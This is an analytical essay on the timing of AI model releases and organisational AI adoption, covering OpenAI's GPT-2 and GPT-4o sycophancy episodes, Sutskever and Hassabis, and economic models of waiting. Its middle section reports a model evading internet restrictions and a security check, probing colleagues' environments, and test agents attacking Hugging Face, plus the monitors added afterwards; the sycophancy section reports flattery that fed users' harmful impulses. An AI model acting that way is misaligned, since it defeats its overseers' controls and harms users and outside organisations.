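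But OpenAI adopted this schedule three months after first withholding the model, so Brundage's description fits the period from May onwards better than February. OpenAI also seems to have softened its own account. Mowshowitz quotes it as saying that the company "didn't release the model", while the current text reads "initially didn't release the model".

Mowshowitz thinks the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew how people would use it. A developer can't recall a model that anyone can download, so it made sense to find out more first. Users had to wait nine months for the full model, which seems a small loss because it wasn't very useful.

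The dispute affects who bears the burden of proof before a release. Brundage fears that if OpenAI remembers its past caution as a mistake, it will treat concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". About seven weeks after Nolan reported his warning, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update that had passed its tests but made some testers uneasy.

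### What ChatGPT's users found in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, which ChatGPT supplied.

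OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company trains a model by scoring the model's answers on several measures and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

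Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

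A larger A/B test would probably have missed the problem too, because OpenAI was measuring approval and the problem was that the model had become too good at winning it. After the launch, people could describe their conversations in their own words and show them to each other, which gave OpenAI much more information than a thumbs-up could.

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in wide use for about four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

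OpenAI then changed its launch process. It began adding tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results looked good. It promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions, to consider a trial phase with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These changes partly address Brundage's concern, because a tester's unease can now stop a launch.

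OpenAI presents the episode as evidence that real-world use reveals what tests miss. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the company could have caught the fault earlier if it had tested for a risk it already knew about or listened to its testers. The frequent small releases that Trager recommends also didn't prevent the fault. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o within a year and had expected this one to be fairly subtle.

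OpenAI probably did need a public release to learn how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. No laboratory test would have shown this, because people developed the habit by using the product. The habit also made sycophancy a more serious fault than it would have been in a tool for writing code.

OpenAI learned these lessons from people who hadn't volunteered. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had already told Nolan in March that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI's account contains no estimate of how many people the update harmed, so it is hard to say whether the lessons were worth the harm.

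### The straight shot

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The company has raised $3 billion to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and originally planned to release nothing until it had succeeded. In November 2025 he discussed this "straight shot" plan with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

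Sutskever's main argument for waiting is that selling products draws a company into a "rat race", where competition forces it into difficult trade-offs. SSI can concentrate on research and come out only when it is ready. He also thinks SSI has enough resources to compete, because its rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and much of their staff's time on sales and product features, leaving less for research than their budgets suggest. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total.

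When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because he saw a lot of value in having the best AI out in the world. Patel then argued that aeroplanes and Linux had become safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them.

The Decoder reported that Sutskever conceded a gradual release "might be necessary". In the interview, he went further, saying that SSI would release its system gradually even if it went straight for superintelligence, and that any plan would include a gradual release. The only question, he said, was what to release first. He also expected a superintelligence to start out like a brilliant 15-year-old and to learn each job by trial and error after its release.

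OpenAI's and SSI's plans differ more than this suggests. In Patel's example, aeroplanes became safer because even a terrible crash left engineers able to improve the next design. OpenAI wants the first failures to happen with weak models for the same reason. If SSI's first release is already more capable than any person, its first serious mistake could be much harder to correct. Releasing that system gradually would limit how many people it can affect at first, but it wouldn't make the system less capable.

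Later in the interview, Sutskever said he now put more weight on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He argued that most people, including most who work on AI, can't imagine how powerful it will become because today's systems still make so many mistakes. He compared this to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. Essays won't convince them, he said, so they need to see the AI itself. He predicted that once AI feels powerful, companies will become much more cautious and governments will want to act.

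That argument is about persuading people rather than finding faults, so it supports public release more strongly than it supports internal trials. Sutskever said only that his change of mind "may" affect SSI's plans.

### Keeping AI in the laboratory longer

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would have preferred a slower path for a different reason. In a 2026 interview, Cleo Abram reminded him that he had told The Guardian a year earlier that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". AlphaFold is a DeepMind system that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

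Hassabis stood by this. He told Abram that, ideally, the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of AGI, much as physicists do at CERN, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. This might have taken a decade or two longer. In the meantime, specialised systems like AlphaFold could have brought cures, new materials and new sources of energy.

His plan avoids the choice between using general-purpose models now and waiting until AGI for AI's benefits, but it would have changed which benefits came first. A hospital might have had new drugs sooner, but it probably wouldn't have had an AI scribe, which depends on a model that can follow an ordinary conversation.

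Hassabis also described benefits of the faster path. People can use AI that is only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and he thinks society will adjust better to a series of steps than to a single shock. He added that developers can't fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them, however good the in-house testing is. DeepMind releases its own general-purpose model, Gemini, which gives him a commercial reason to defend public release but not to wish for an extra decade or two in the laboratory, so that wish is more telling.

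Hassabis's preferred path also depended on cooperation. If one company had kept its models in the laboratory while its rivals released theirs, the public would still have encountered general-purpose AI at about the same time. Hassabis accepts this and says developers have to deal with the world as they find it.

### When the first users are employees

A developer can also learn from a model's use without releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. When some OpenAI staff used it under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests hadn't revealed.

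In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to submit results to a public website. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately evaded a security check that had blocked it.

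Earlier models had given up when they met similar restrictions. This complicates OpenAI's premise of continuity. The new model may have been only somewhat more persistent and skilful than the last, but that was enough to turn a harmless failure into a real breach. Experience with earlier models could have misled the company by suggesting that the restrictions worked.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained them to improve. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of a model's actions, because each action can look acceptable even when the overall result isn't. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

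OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

This is the clearest example of how iterative deployment is supposed to work. Faults found in use became tests, and OpenAI says that models that did better on those tests also behaved better in later use. But OpenAI published no figures and was judging its own work. Replaying old situations also can't show how well the safeguards would handle new ones. And in one of the "low-severity" incidents, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments.

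OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience showed the value of supervised use, but it didn't support public release because no customer had used the model.

The results the model posted also spread beyond OpenAI. The company quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the competitors that built on it. This did no apparent harm and helped the people working on the benchmark, but a model that OpenAI had withheld from the public still affected work outside the company.

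### Harm during testing

OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July 2026. According to its later technical report, it found the same day that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

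None of these organisations had chosen to take part in a test. The harm to them didn't come from a customer using a product, so delaying a product launch would not by itself have protected them. A model can do damage as soon as it can act on the outside world, whether or not the public can buy it.

Despite these incidents, withholding a model still prevents some harm. Criminals can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, and a sycophantic model can't mislead 500 million people if only its developer's staff talk to it. Incident counts are also no basis for comparing the risks of withholding and releasing models, because an attack on a company tends to become known, while much of the harm from a released product may be in many small cases that nobody reports.

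The incidents weaken the case for a straight shot, because SSI will also have to train and test its systems, and without earlier releases it would have less experience of how they fail. Sutskever's supporters could reply that a company with no launch dates can isolate its systems more strictly and test them more slowly, and that commercial pressure is one reason others test badly. That is plausible, but SSI would have to show that its isolation works, and outsiders would struggle to check this if it released nothing.

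Iterative deployment also needs to change. Developers have usually treated release as the step that needs the most care, but models that can act on their own need that care from the first test. Developers could start in an isolated environment, then let staff use the model under supervision, then give it to a small outside group, and only then release it to the public. The earlier steps should reveal most faults in how the model behaves on its own, but the later ones would still be needed to learn what people do with it.

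A developer also has to be willing to stop between steps. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment works only if the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop. He also thinks a developer can responsibly move faster if it keeps control of the model, because it then has better options when something goes wrong. For example, OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within a day because it had kept control of the model.

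OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It might offer them only to trusted users, or keep the AI private and release tools and technologies it has developed. The second option would be close to what Hassabis wanted, because the public would get the discoveries before it got the system that made them. OpenAI has already dropped a launch, that of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after learning enough about the model's faults without help from the public.

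## The case for waiting for better models

An organisation may have good reason to wait if it expects a much better AI model next year, even when the current one is safe and useful. A system it builds today may be out of date before it has paid for itself. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s.

### Expecting something better

In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that economists who study how fast firms adopt new technology had neglected what those firms expect to happen next. A manufacturer may have good reason to turn down a profitable new machine if it expects a better one, though the refusal looks irrational to anyone who assumes the machine won't improve. Rosenberg later reprinted the article in a book, as *On technological expectations* (1983).

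News of a discovery can be enough to make buyers delay purchases of existing technology, according to a model by Balcer and Lippman described in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of economic research (Hoppe, 2002). Epic's customers received news of that kind in August 2025, when the company announced its own AI scribe.

Weiss (1994) tested Rosenberg's argument in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* and found support for it. He studied makers of printed circuit boards that were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a new way of attaching components. According to Hoppe, uncertainty about further progress discouraged these firms from adopting the existing version, and firms with more skill and knowledge were less inclined to adopt early. So the firms that wait can be the more knowledgeable ones, contrary to what the theory of absorptive capacity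 might suggest.

A long delay doesn't prove that waiting was wise, though. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no big American steelmaker adopted it until 1964. By 1980 about 80 per cent of American capacity used it. One economist in Hoppe's survey suggests that firms were waiting for the furnace to mature, but the same dates would also fit an industry that was simply slow to change.

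Rosenberg's argument poses a problem for governments. Paul David, who wrote the history of factory electrification, pointed out in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that when policy speeds up innovation in industries that make equipment, buyers expect their purchases to lose value sooner and may delay them. A government that pays for faster AI development while urging firms to adopt today's AI could therefore undermine its own push for adoption, at least where systems are hard to upgrade.

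### A long job that finishes sooner if it starts later

The simplest case for waiting comes from *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-serious 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues. They asked when researchers with a fixed budget should buy a computer and start a long calculation. They relied on Moore's law, which they took to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

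Suppose a job would take N months on a computer bought today. If the researchers wait s months before buying, the new machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast. Counting from today, the job will finish after

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Suppose a job would take 41.2 months on today's computer. If the researchers wait 12 months, they can buy a computer 1.59 times as fast, which does the job in 26 months. They finish 38 months from now, about three months earlier than if they had started at once, and have the first year free. Twelve months is the best wait for this job because each extra month after that saves less than a month of computing.

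If computers double in speed every 18 months, a job that would take less than about 26 months (18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) should start immediately, because waiting would take more time than the faster machine would save. Researchers with a longer job should wait until the latest machine could do it in 26 months. If computers doubled in speed every six months, the threshold would fall to less than nine months, and far more jobs would be worth delaying.

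*Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on studying stars through their vibrations, cites the 26-month rule when discussing computing plans. Its author had helped build a specialised parallel computer, but processor speeds quadrupled soon after it was finished, so a machine with only 16 of the newer processors could have matched it. By then, the original machine had already made a new method of analysis feasible.

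The calculation also depends on computers improving during the wait. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If computers had not improved at all during the 12-month wait, the 41.2-month job would have finished after 53.2 months.

Buying an AI system differs from running one long calculation in two ways that weaken the case for waiting. The calculation is useless until it finishes, while an AI scribe that works can save a doctor time in its first week. Gottbrath and colleagues also assumed that researchers who started early would be stuck with the old computer. If they could move the unfinished job to the faster machine after 12 months without losing time or work, they would finish after 30.4 months, well ahead of those who had waited, so the advantage of waiting here depends entirely on the early starter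 being unable to upgrade.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody expects the technology to improve, as long as its value is uncertain and the buyer can't get the money back.

Suppose a hospital can rebuild its records system for 100. The benefits will be worth either 160 or 60, with equal probability, and the hospital will know which in a year. On average they are worth 110, so investing now brings an expected gain of 10. If the hospital waits, it loses the first year's benefits, worth 10, but it can skip the project if the benefits turn out to be low. It gains 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 25. The hospital should wait, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

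If the supplier promised to refund the full 100 after a year, the hospital would have no reason to wait. It could invest now, keep the first year's benefits and return the system if the news was bad. Its expected gain would be 35.

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) worked out how far benefits should exceed costs before an investor goes ahead. Their opening example was a canal through Everglades National Park. The government could always build the canal later, but it couldn't restore the park once the canal was built, so the benefits had to exceed the costs by more than a trivial amount.

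In the simplest version of their model, an investor who is indifferent to risk can pay a fixed cost F at any time for a project whose benefits are currently worth V. This value drifts up or down at an average rate α, with random fluctuations of variance σ² a year. The interest rate is r. The investor should go ahead when

V = F × β / (β − 1),

where β is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = r.

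If the interest rate r and the variance σ² are both 0.02 and expected growth α is zero, β equals 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost. A variance of 0.02 means the value typically moves by about 14 per cent a year, which isn't extreme. In these conditions, the right to invest later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost even when today's benefits only equal the cost. It is still worth 6.3 cents if the benefits are expected to shrink by 5 per cent a year. The required margin depends heavily on the interest rate. If the rate is 5 per cent instead of 2, and expected growth is still zero, the investor should go ahead when benefits reach 1.56 times the cost.

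In the version they published in 1986, McDonald and Siegel assume that investors dislike risk but hold many investments, and still find that, for reasonable inputs, it can be right to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed the approach into a general theory by analogy with financial options. The holder of a share option can buy the share at a set price but doesn't have to. An organisation that could adopt AI but hasn't is in a similar position, and it gives up the option when it commits.

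This argument is much stronger for AI purchases that are hard to reverse. A hospital that can cancel its AI scribe subscription next month has little to gain by keeping its options open. But if it spends years redesigning its records around one supplier's software, it can't recover that effort.

### Deploy, pilot or wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies option theory to a firm deciding what to do about AI when better models are on the way. The firm chooses among three actions today and learns at one later date how good AI has become.

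If a firm deploys AI now, it pays the full cost, benefits from today's AI, and gains some skill from using it. Later it benefits from only part of the improvement in AI, a share called the upgrade capture. If the firm waits, it spends nothing now and deploys later only if doing so is profitable. If it runs a pilot, it pays a smaller cost and builds skill but receives no operating benefit. It then faces the same choice as a firm that waited, but with more skill.

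| Symbol | Meaning | Tewari's value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Economic importance of the task | 1 |
| k | The firm's skill at the start | 0.8 |
| m | Quality of today's AI | 1 |
| M | Quality of AI at the later date, unknown today | average of μ |
| I | Cost of full deployment, which the firm can't recover | 2 |
| δ | Value today of a benefit of 1 at the later date | 0.95 |
| d | Skill gained from full deployment | 0.2 |
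| ℓ | Skill gained from a pilot | 0.4 |
| p | Cost of a pilot | 0.12 |
| ρ | Upgrade capture, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) | varies |

In each period, the benefit of using AI is A × skill × quality. The three actions are therefore worth:

Deploy = A × k × m − I + δ × A × (k + d) × [m + ρ × (μ − m)]

Wait = δ × the average of (A × k × M − I), counting any loss as zero

Pilot = −p + δ × the average of (A × (k + ℓ) × M − I), counting any loss as zero

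Losses count as zero because a firm that hasn't committed can decline to deploy.

Suppose the firm expects AI quality to rise from 1 to 1.8, and its system would capture a fifth of the improvement. If it deploys now, it pays 2 and receives a benefit of 0.8 in the first period, for a net of −1.2. At the later date, its system's expected quality is 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.16. The firm's skill has risen to 1, so the discounted benefit is 0.95 × 1 × 1.16 = 1.102. Deploying now is therefore worth −1.2 + 1.102 = −0.098.

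A pilot is worth 0.117 and waiting is worth 0.014, so the firm should run a pilot. But if the system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, its later quality would be 1.64 and the discounted benefit would be 1.558. Deployment would then be worth 0.358, and the firm should deploy at once instead of running a pilot.

The pilot does much better than waiting because it makes later deployment profitable in many more cases. A firm that waited needs AI of quality 2.5 for deployment to be profitable, but a firm that ran a pilot needs only 1.67. With the spread of outcomes Tewari uses, the firm that waited deploys about 5 per cent of the time and the firm that ran a pilot about 57 per cent. More uncertainty about future AI would make both waiting and piloting more valuable, since the firm can deploy if the outcome is good and choose not to if it is bad. The added uncertainty wouldn't affect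 the value of deploying now, which depends only on the average outcome.

### Why faster progress can delay deployment

Tewari finds that expecting faster progress can make full deployment today less attractive, even though it makes AI more valuable. He calls this the "AI waiting paradox". The table illustrates it with his inputs. Some values are his, and the rest follow from his equations.

| Expected future quality | Deploy, upgrade capture 0.2 | Deploy, upgrade capture 0.8 | Pilot | Wait | Upgrade capture at which deploying becomes best |
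|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.174 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.73 |

When expected quality rises from 1.8 to 2.4, deployment that captures little of the upgrade becomes more valuable and turns a small profit. But the pilot's value rises more than five times as much, because a firm that hasn't yet built its system can use all of the improvement. Deployment therefore becomes less attractive only relative to the alternatives.

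In Tewari's numerical examples, faster progress can also strengthen the case for deploying now. At an expected quality of 1.4, a system has to capture about two-thirds of the improvement to justify deploying now. At 1.8, a little under half is enough because there is more improvement to capture. At 2.4, the requirement rises to almost three-quarters because the pilot is so valuable. Tewari doesn't claim that this pattern holds everywhere.

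Pure waiting benefits much less. It is never the best option in the two lower rows, where progress is fast, and it beats the pilot only at 1.4, where AI improves too little for most firms to adopt it later. Despite the name of the paradox, Tewari's results mostly favour running a pilot over doing nothing.

### Testing the assumptions

Tewari chose his inputs to illustrate the possibilities and didn't estimate them from real firms. One assumption that matters a great deal is that a pilot adds 0.4 to the firm's skill, while full deployment adds only 0.2. Yet he writes that deployment may teach more, because it exposes the firm to real working conditions.

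If a firm learned only as much from the pilot as from deployment, the pilot's value at an expected quality of 1.8 would fall from 0.117 to −0.045, and a firm with low upgrade capture should wait. If it learned as much from deployment as from the pilot, deployment's value would rise from −0.098 to 0.122, and the same firm should deploy at once. Waiting, piloting and deploying can therefore each be the best choice, depending on how much people learn from a pilot and from deployment. The equations can't settle that for a hospital, which has to ask what its clinicians would learn from a full year of ordinary visits that they wouldn't learn from a trial in one clinic.

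Tewari also assumes that a firm that deploys early can't later pay to rebuild its system. If it could rebuild at half the original cost and then capture all the improvement, the value of deployment with low upgrade capture would rise only from −0.098 to −0.070. At a quarter of the original cost, the value would rise to 0.079, which beats waiting but not the pilot.

Tewari also assumes that the firm can't withdraw. This doesn't matter in the equations, because there the system costs nothing to run and always brings some benefit. But a real hospital pays subscriptions and has to check notes for errors, so it might well want to stop. If stopping avoided much of the cost, early deployment would be less risky than Tewari suggests.

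His equations multiply skill by AI quality, so better AI makes skill more valuable. When quality rises from 1 to 1.8, a firm with skill of 0.8 gains 0.64 and a firm with skill of 1.2 gains 0.96. This is a large part of why a pilot is worthwhile when progress is fast. If better AI made organisational skill less necessary, a pilot would be worth less and waiting could look better.

The equations also have only one later date, when the uncertainty ends and the firm makes its final choice. In practice, a firm that waits for next year's AI will probably hear that an even better version is coming the year after. An organisation that waits for AGI might keep waiting for decades, and the benefits it misses add up. With Tewari's inputs, a system that never improved would still bring a benefit of 0.8 each period. Even with later benefits discounted, it would repay its cost of 2 in the third period.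 The equations can justify skipping one generation of AI, but they give little support to waiting ten periods for something much better.

Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI and business software, and he discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject he writes about. His advice to run pilots and buy replaceable components could benefit such an investor. Anyone can check his algebra, so his employer is more a reason to question his inputs, especially his generous assumption about how much a pilot teaches.

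### Rivals and fast followers

Business advice often treats waiting as a respectable choice, even when the advice comes from companies that sell AI. In a post at the end of 2025, Microsoft described the choice between leading and being a "fast follower", which means waiting to "let the technology mature and blueprints emerge" to avoid paying for one change after another while AI is still developing quickly. Microsoft calls the arguments for both reasonable and concludes that the real risk is "moving without learning". It also warns that by the time a competitive advantage is obvious, the chance to gain it has gone. Microsoft offers no evidence for this warning, which encourages customers to buy sooner.

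A firm that waits can lose business to rivals. Tewari subtracts this loss from the value of waiting or piloting. In his example with low upgrade capture, a pilot beats deployment by 0.215, or about a quarter of one period's benefit from today's AI, so the firm should deploy only if its losses from delay would exceed that. McDonald and Siegel also considered that an opportunity could suddenly become worthless, for instance because another company launches a better product. The more likely this is, the less an investor should wait.

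But rivals can also be a reason to wait. In Hoppe's model, two firms are considering a new technology that may or may not work, and the first to adopt it shows the other whether it does. If both think the technology will probably work, each tries to adopt first, and they may do so too early. If they are doubtful enough, each would rather let the other take the risk. A small fall in confidence can turn the race into a waiting contest and leave both firms better off, because neither wastes money trying to beat the other.

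The evidence Hoppe collected is mixed. Between 1964 and 1967, American newspapers whose only local rival had closed were less likely than others to adopt offset printing presses, which suggests that competition sped up adoption. A study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that expectations and firm size mattered, but found little sign that firms were influenced by how many others had adopted or by their place in the order of adoption. A hospital with no competitor nearby probably has more in common with the newspapers without a local rival, because it won't lose patients by buying a scribe a year late.

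### What watching can't teach

A firm that waits can learn from others' mistakes for free. In a model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, every firm prefers that another go first, and there is some chance that nobody ever adopts the technology. That is a problem for a government that wants it to spread, and it gives some support to CSIS's proposal to pay for experiments that other firms can copy.

But other firms' experience is better evidence of how good a product is than of whether a particular organisation can use it. A hospital can read about an AI scribe's error rate elsewhere and still not know whether its own records are consistent enough, which of its notes need a specialist's judgment, or whether its doctors will stop reading the drafts carefully. In Tewari's terms, an organisation that waits gets better AI but doesn't add to its skill.

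A pilot is worth more than waiting only if it answers questions that will still matter when the AI model changes. Tewari recommends studying, for example, who is responsible for the work, how to measure the quality of the results, and whether the organisation can lawfully use its data. A demonstration built around one product's current interface may impress the board but teach the organisation almost nothing it can use with the next product. Tewari also thinks an organisation should decide in advance which results would lead it to deploy or to stop. Otherwise it may keep paying for pilots indefinitely.

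### Building something replaceable

A firm can also reduce the penalty for moving early by making the parts of its system easy to replace. The hospital could keep its data and tests separate from the scribe, and require the supplier to let it export both. This raises upgrade capture, which in Tewari's example changes deployment from the worst choice to the best.

Tewari acknowledges that a flexible design can make a system slower, more complicated and more expensive, but he leaves those drawbacks out of his equations. In his model, at an expected quality of 1.8, deployment with upgrade capture of 0.8 is worth 0.241 more than a pilot, or about 12 per cent of the cost of deployment. If the flexible design added more than that to the cost, the firm should run the pilot first.

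## The case against spreading immature systems too fast

A firm deciding when to buy AI can ignore the harm its use does to other people. If thousands of firms ignore the same harm, a technology that is profitable for each of them may spread too fast for society. Economists who study this disagree mainly about how a society learns that a technology is dangerous, and whether it can learn this before most people depend on it.

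### A promising technology that may go wrong

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy whose sectors all use an old, safe technology. A new technology improves faster, and each sector can switch to it at any time. But there is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy. Most sectors would then want to switch back, but some couldn't. They suggest that schools might be unable to stop using ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

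As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if one is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, they should put the chance at 8 per cent, and after 40 years at 3 per cent.

In the simplest case, a sector should switch when

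N − O > p × h × s × [O / (r − g_O) + (d − 1) × N / (r − g_N)].

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, p is the current chance that a disaster is coming, h is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and s is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is the total loss to a sector that can't switch back, which gives up the old technology's output for good and suffers harm of d times its new output every year. The interest rate r and the growth rates g_O and g_N convert these endless losses into their total value today.

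In the paper's example, the interest rate is 4 per cent, the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, half the sectors that switch can't go back, and the harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Adoption times for growth rates in between can be calculated from the paper's equation.

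| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up as the chance of disaster falls, because the expected loss is proportional to that chance. Each time the chance halves, a sector can accept roughly twice as much potential harm.

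Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, because it soon becomes much better than the old one, but after 30 years fewer sectors should be using it. A sector stuck with harm worth three times its output loses twice its output every year. If the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the total loss in today's money is about 143 times the current year's output. At 3.8 per cent it is 1,000 times, because the harm grows with the technology. Most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology also lies far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of it.

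This result depends on the harm being large and lasting. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth justifies more adoption when the harm is smaller than a sector's output. If every sector could switch back, the right side of the equation would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The figure of 1,000 is so high partly because 3.8 per cent is very close to the interest rate and the model assumes that nobody ever finds a way to reduce the harm. The initial 20 per cent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are, so the example does not justify putting off AI for 40 years.

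Their argument that firms will move too fast depends less on exact numbers. Suppose each firm measures the harm its AI does as a multiple of its output but counts only the square root, so that a firm doing harm worth four times its output behaves as if the harm were only twice its output. With the slower-growing technology, 92 per cent of sectors would have switched after 30 years, instead of the ideal 29 per cent. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, because harmful uses can be profitable. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company.

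A single tax on AI can't correct the order in which sectors adopt it, so Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox," which differs from the sandboxes in the US AI Action Plan. Low-harm sectors could adopt AI freely, while high-harm sectors would have to wait until a set date. For example, a government could let hospitals use AI scribes, whose drafts a doctor checks, but forbid, for now, software that prescribes drugs on its own.

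### Whether waiting teaches anything

Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They also think people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. If people learned nothing from years without a disaster and the chance of disaster stayed at 20 per cent, the equation implies that only about 1 per cent of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology after 40 years. Society would then have a good reason to try the technology somewhere just to learn about the danger.

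Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm comes to light only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 35 per cent chance of being dangerous, in which case it also does harm of 3 in each period. The expected net loss is 0.05 per period, so a government that could not learn whether the AI is dangerous should forbid it.

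But the government should allow full use at once if doing so would reveal any danger in the first period and it could then stop. It expects to lose 0.05 in the first period and has a 65 per cent chance of gaining 1 in the second. If it values that later gain at 95 per cent of a present one, the expected total is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.65, or about 0.57.

In Gans's model, if nobody can stop using AI once they have started, full use would lose 0.10 on average. The government should still allow some use, about 46 per cent with these inputs, because the chance of discovering the harm rises in proportion to the number of users. If the chance of danger was only 25 per cent, a government that couldn't learn would allow full use, but one that could learn should limit it to about 76 per cent. So when use is irreversible, the prospect of learning favours more use if danger seems likely and less if it seems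 unlikely.

Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model can break into a computer without releasing the model to the public. Gans thinks laboratories are much worse at testing for harms that depend on how people react. For example, a short trial might show that AI makes students harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the longer-term benefits of the personal tuition it could give them.

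### Easy to change early, hard to change late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology when it is new but doesn't yet know what to change. By the time the harm is obvious, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

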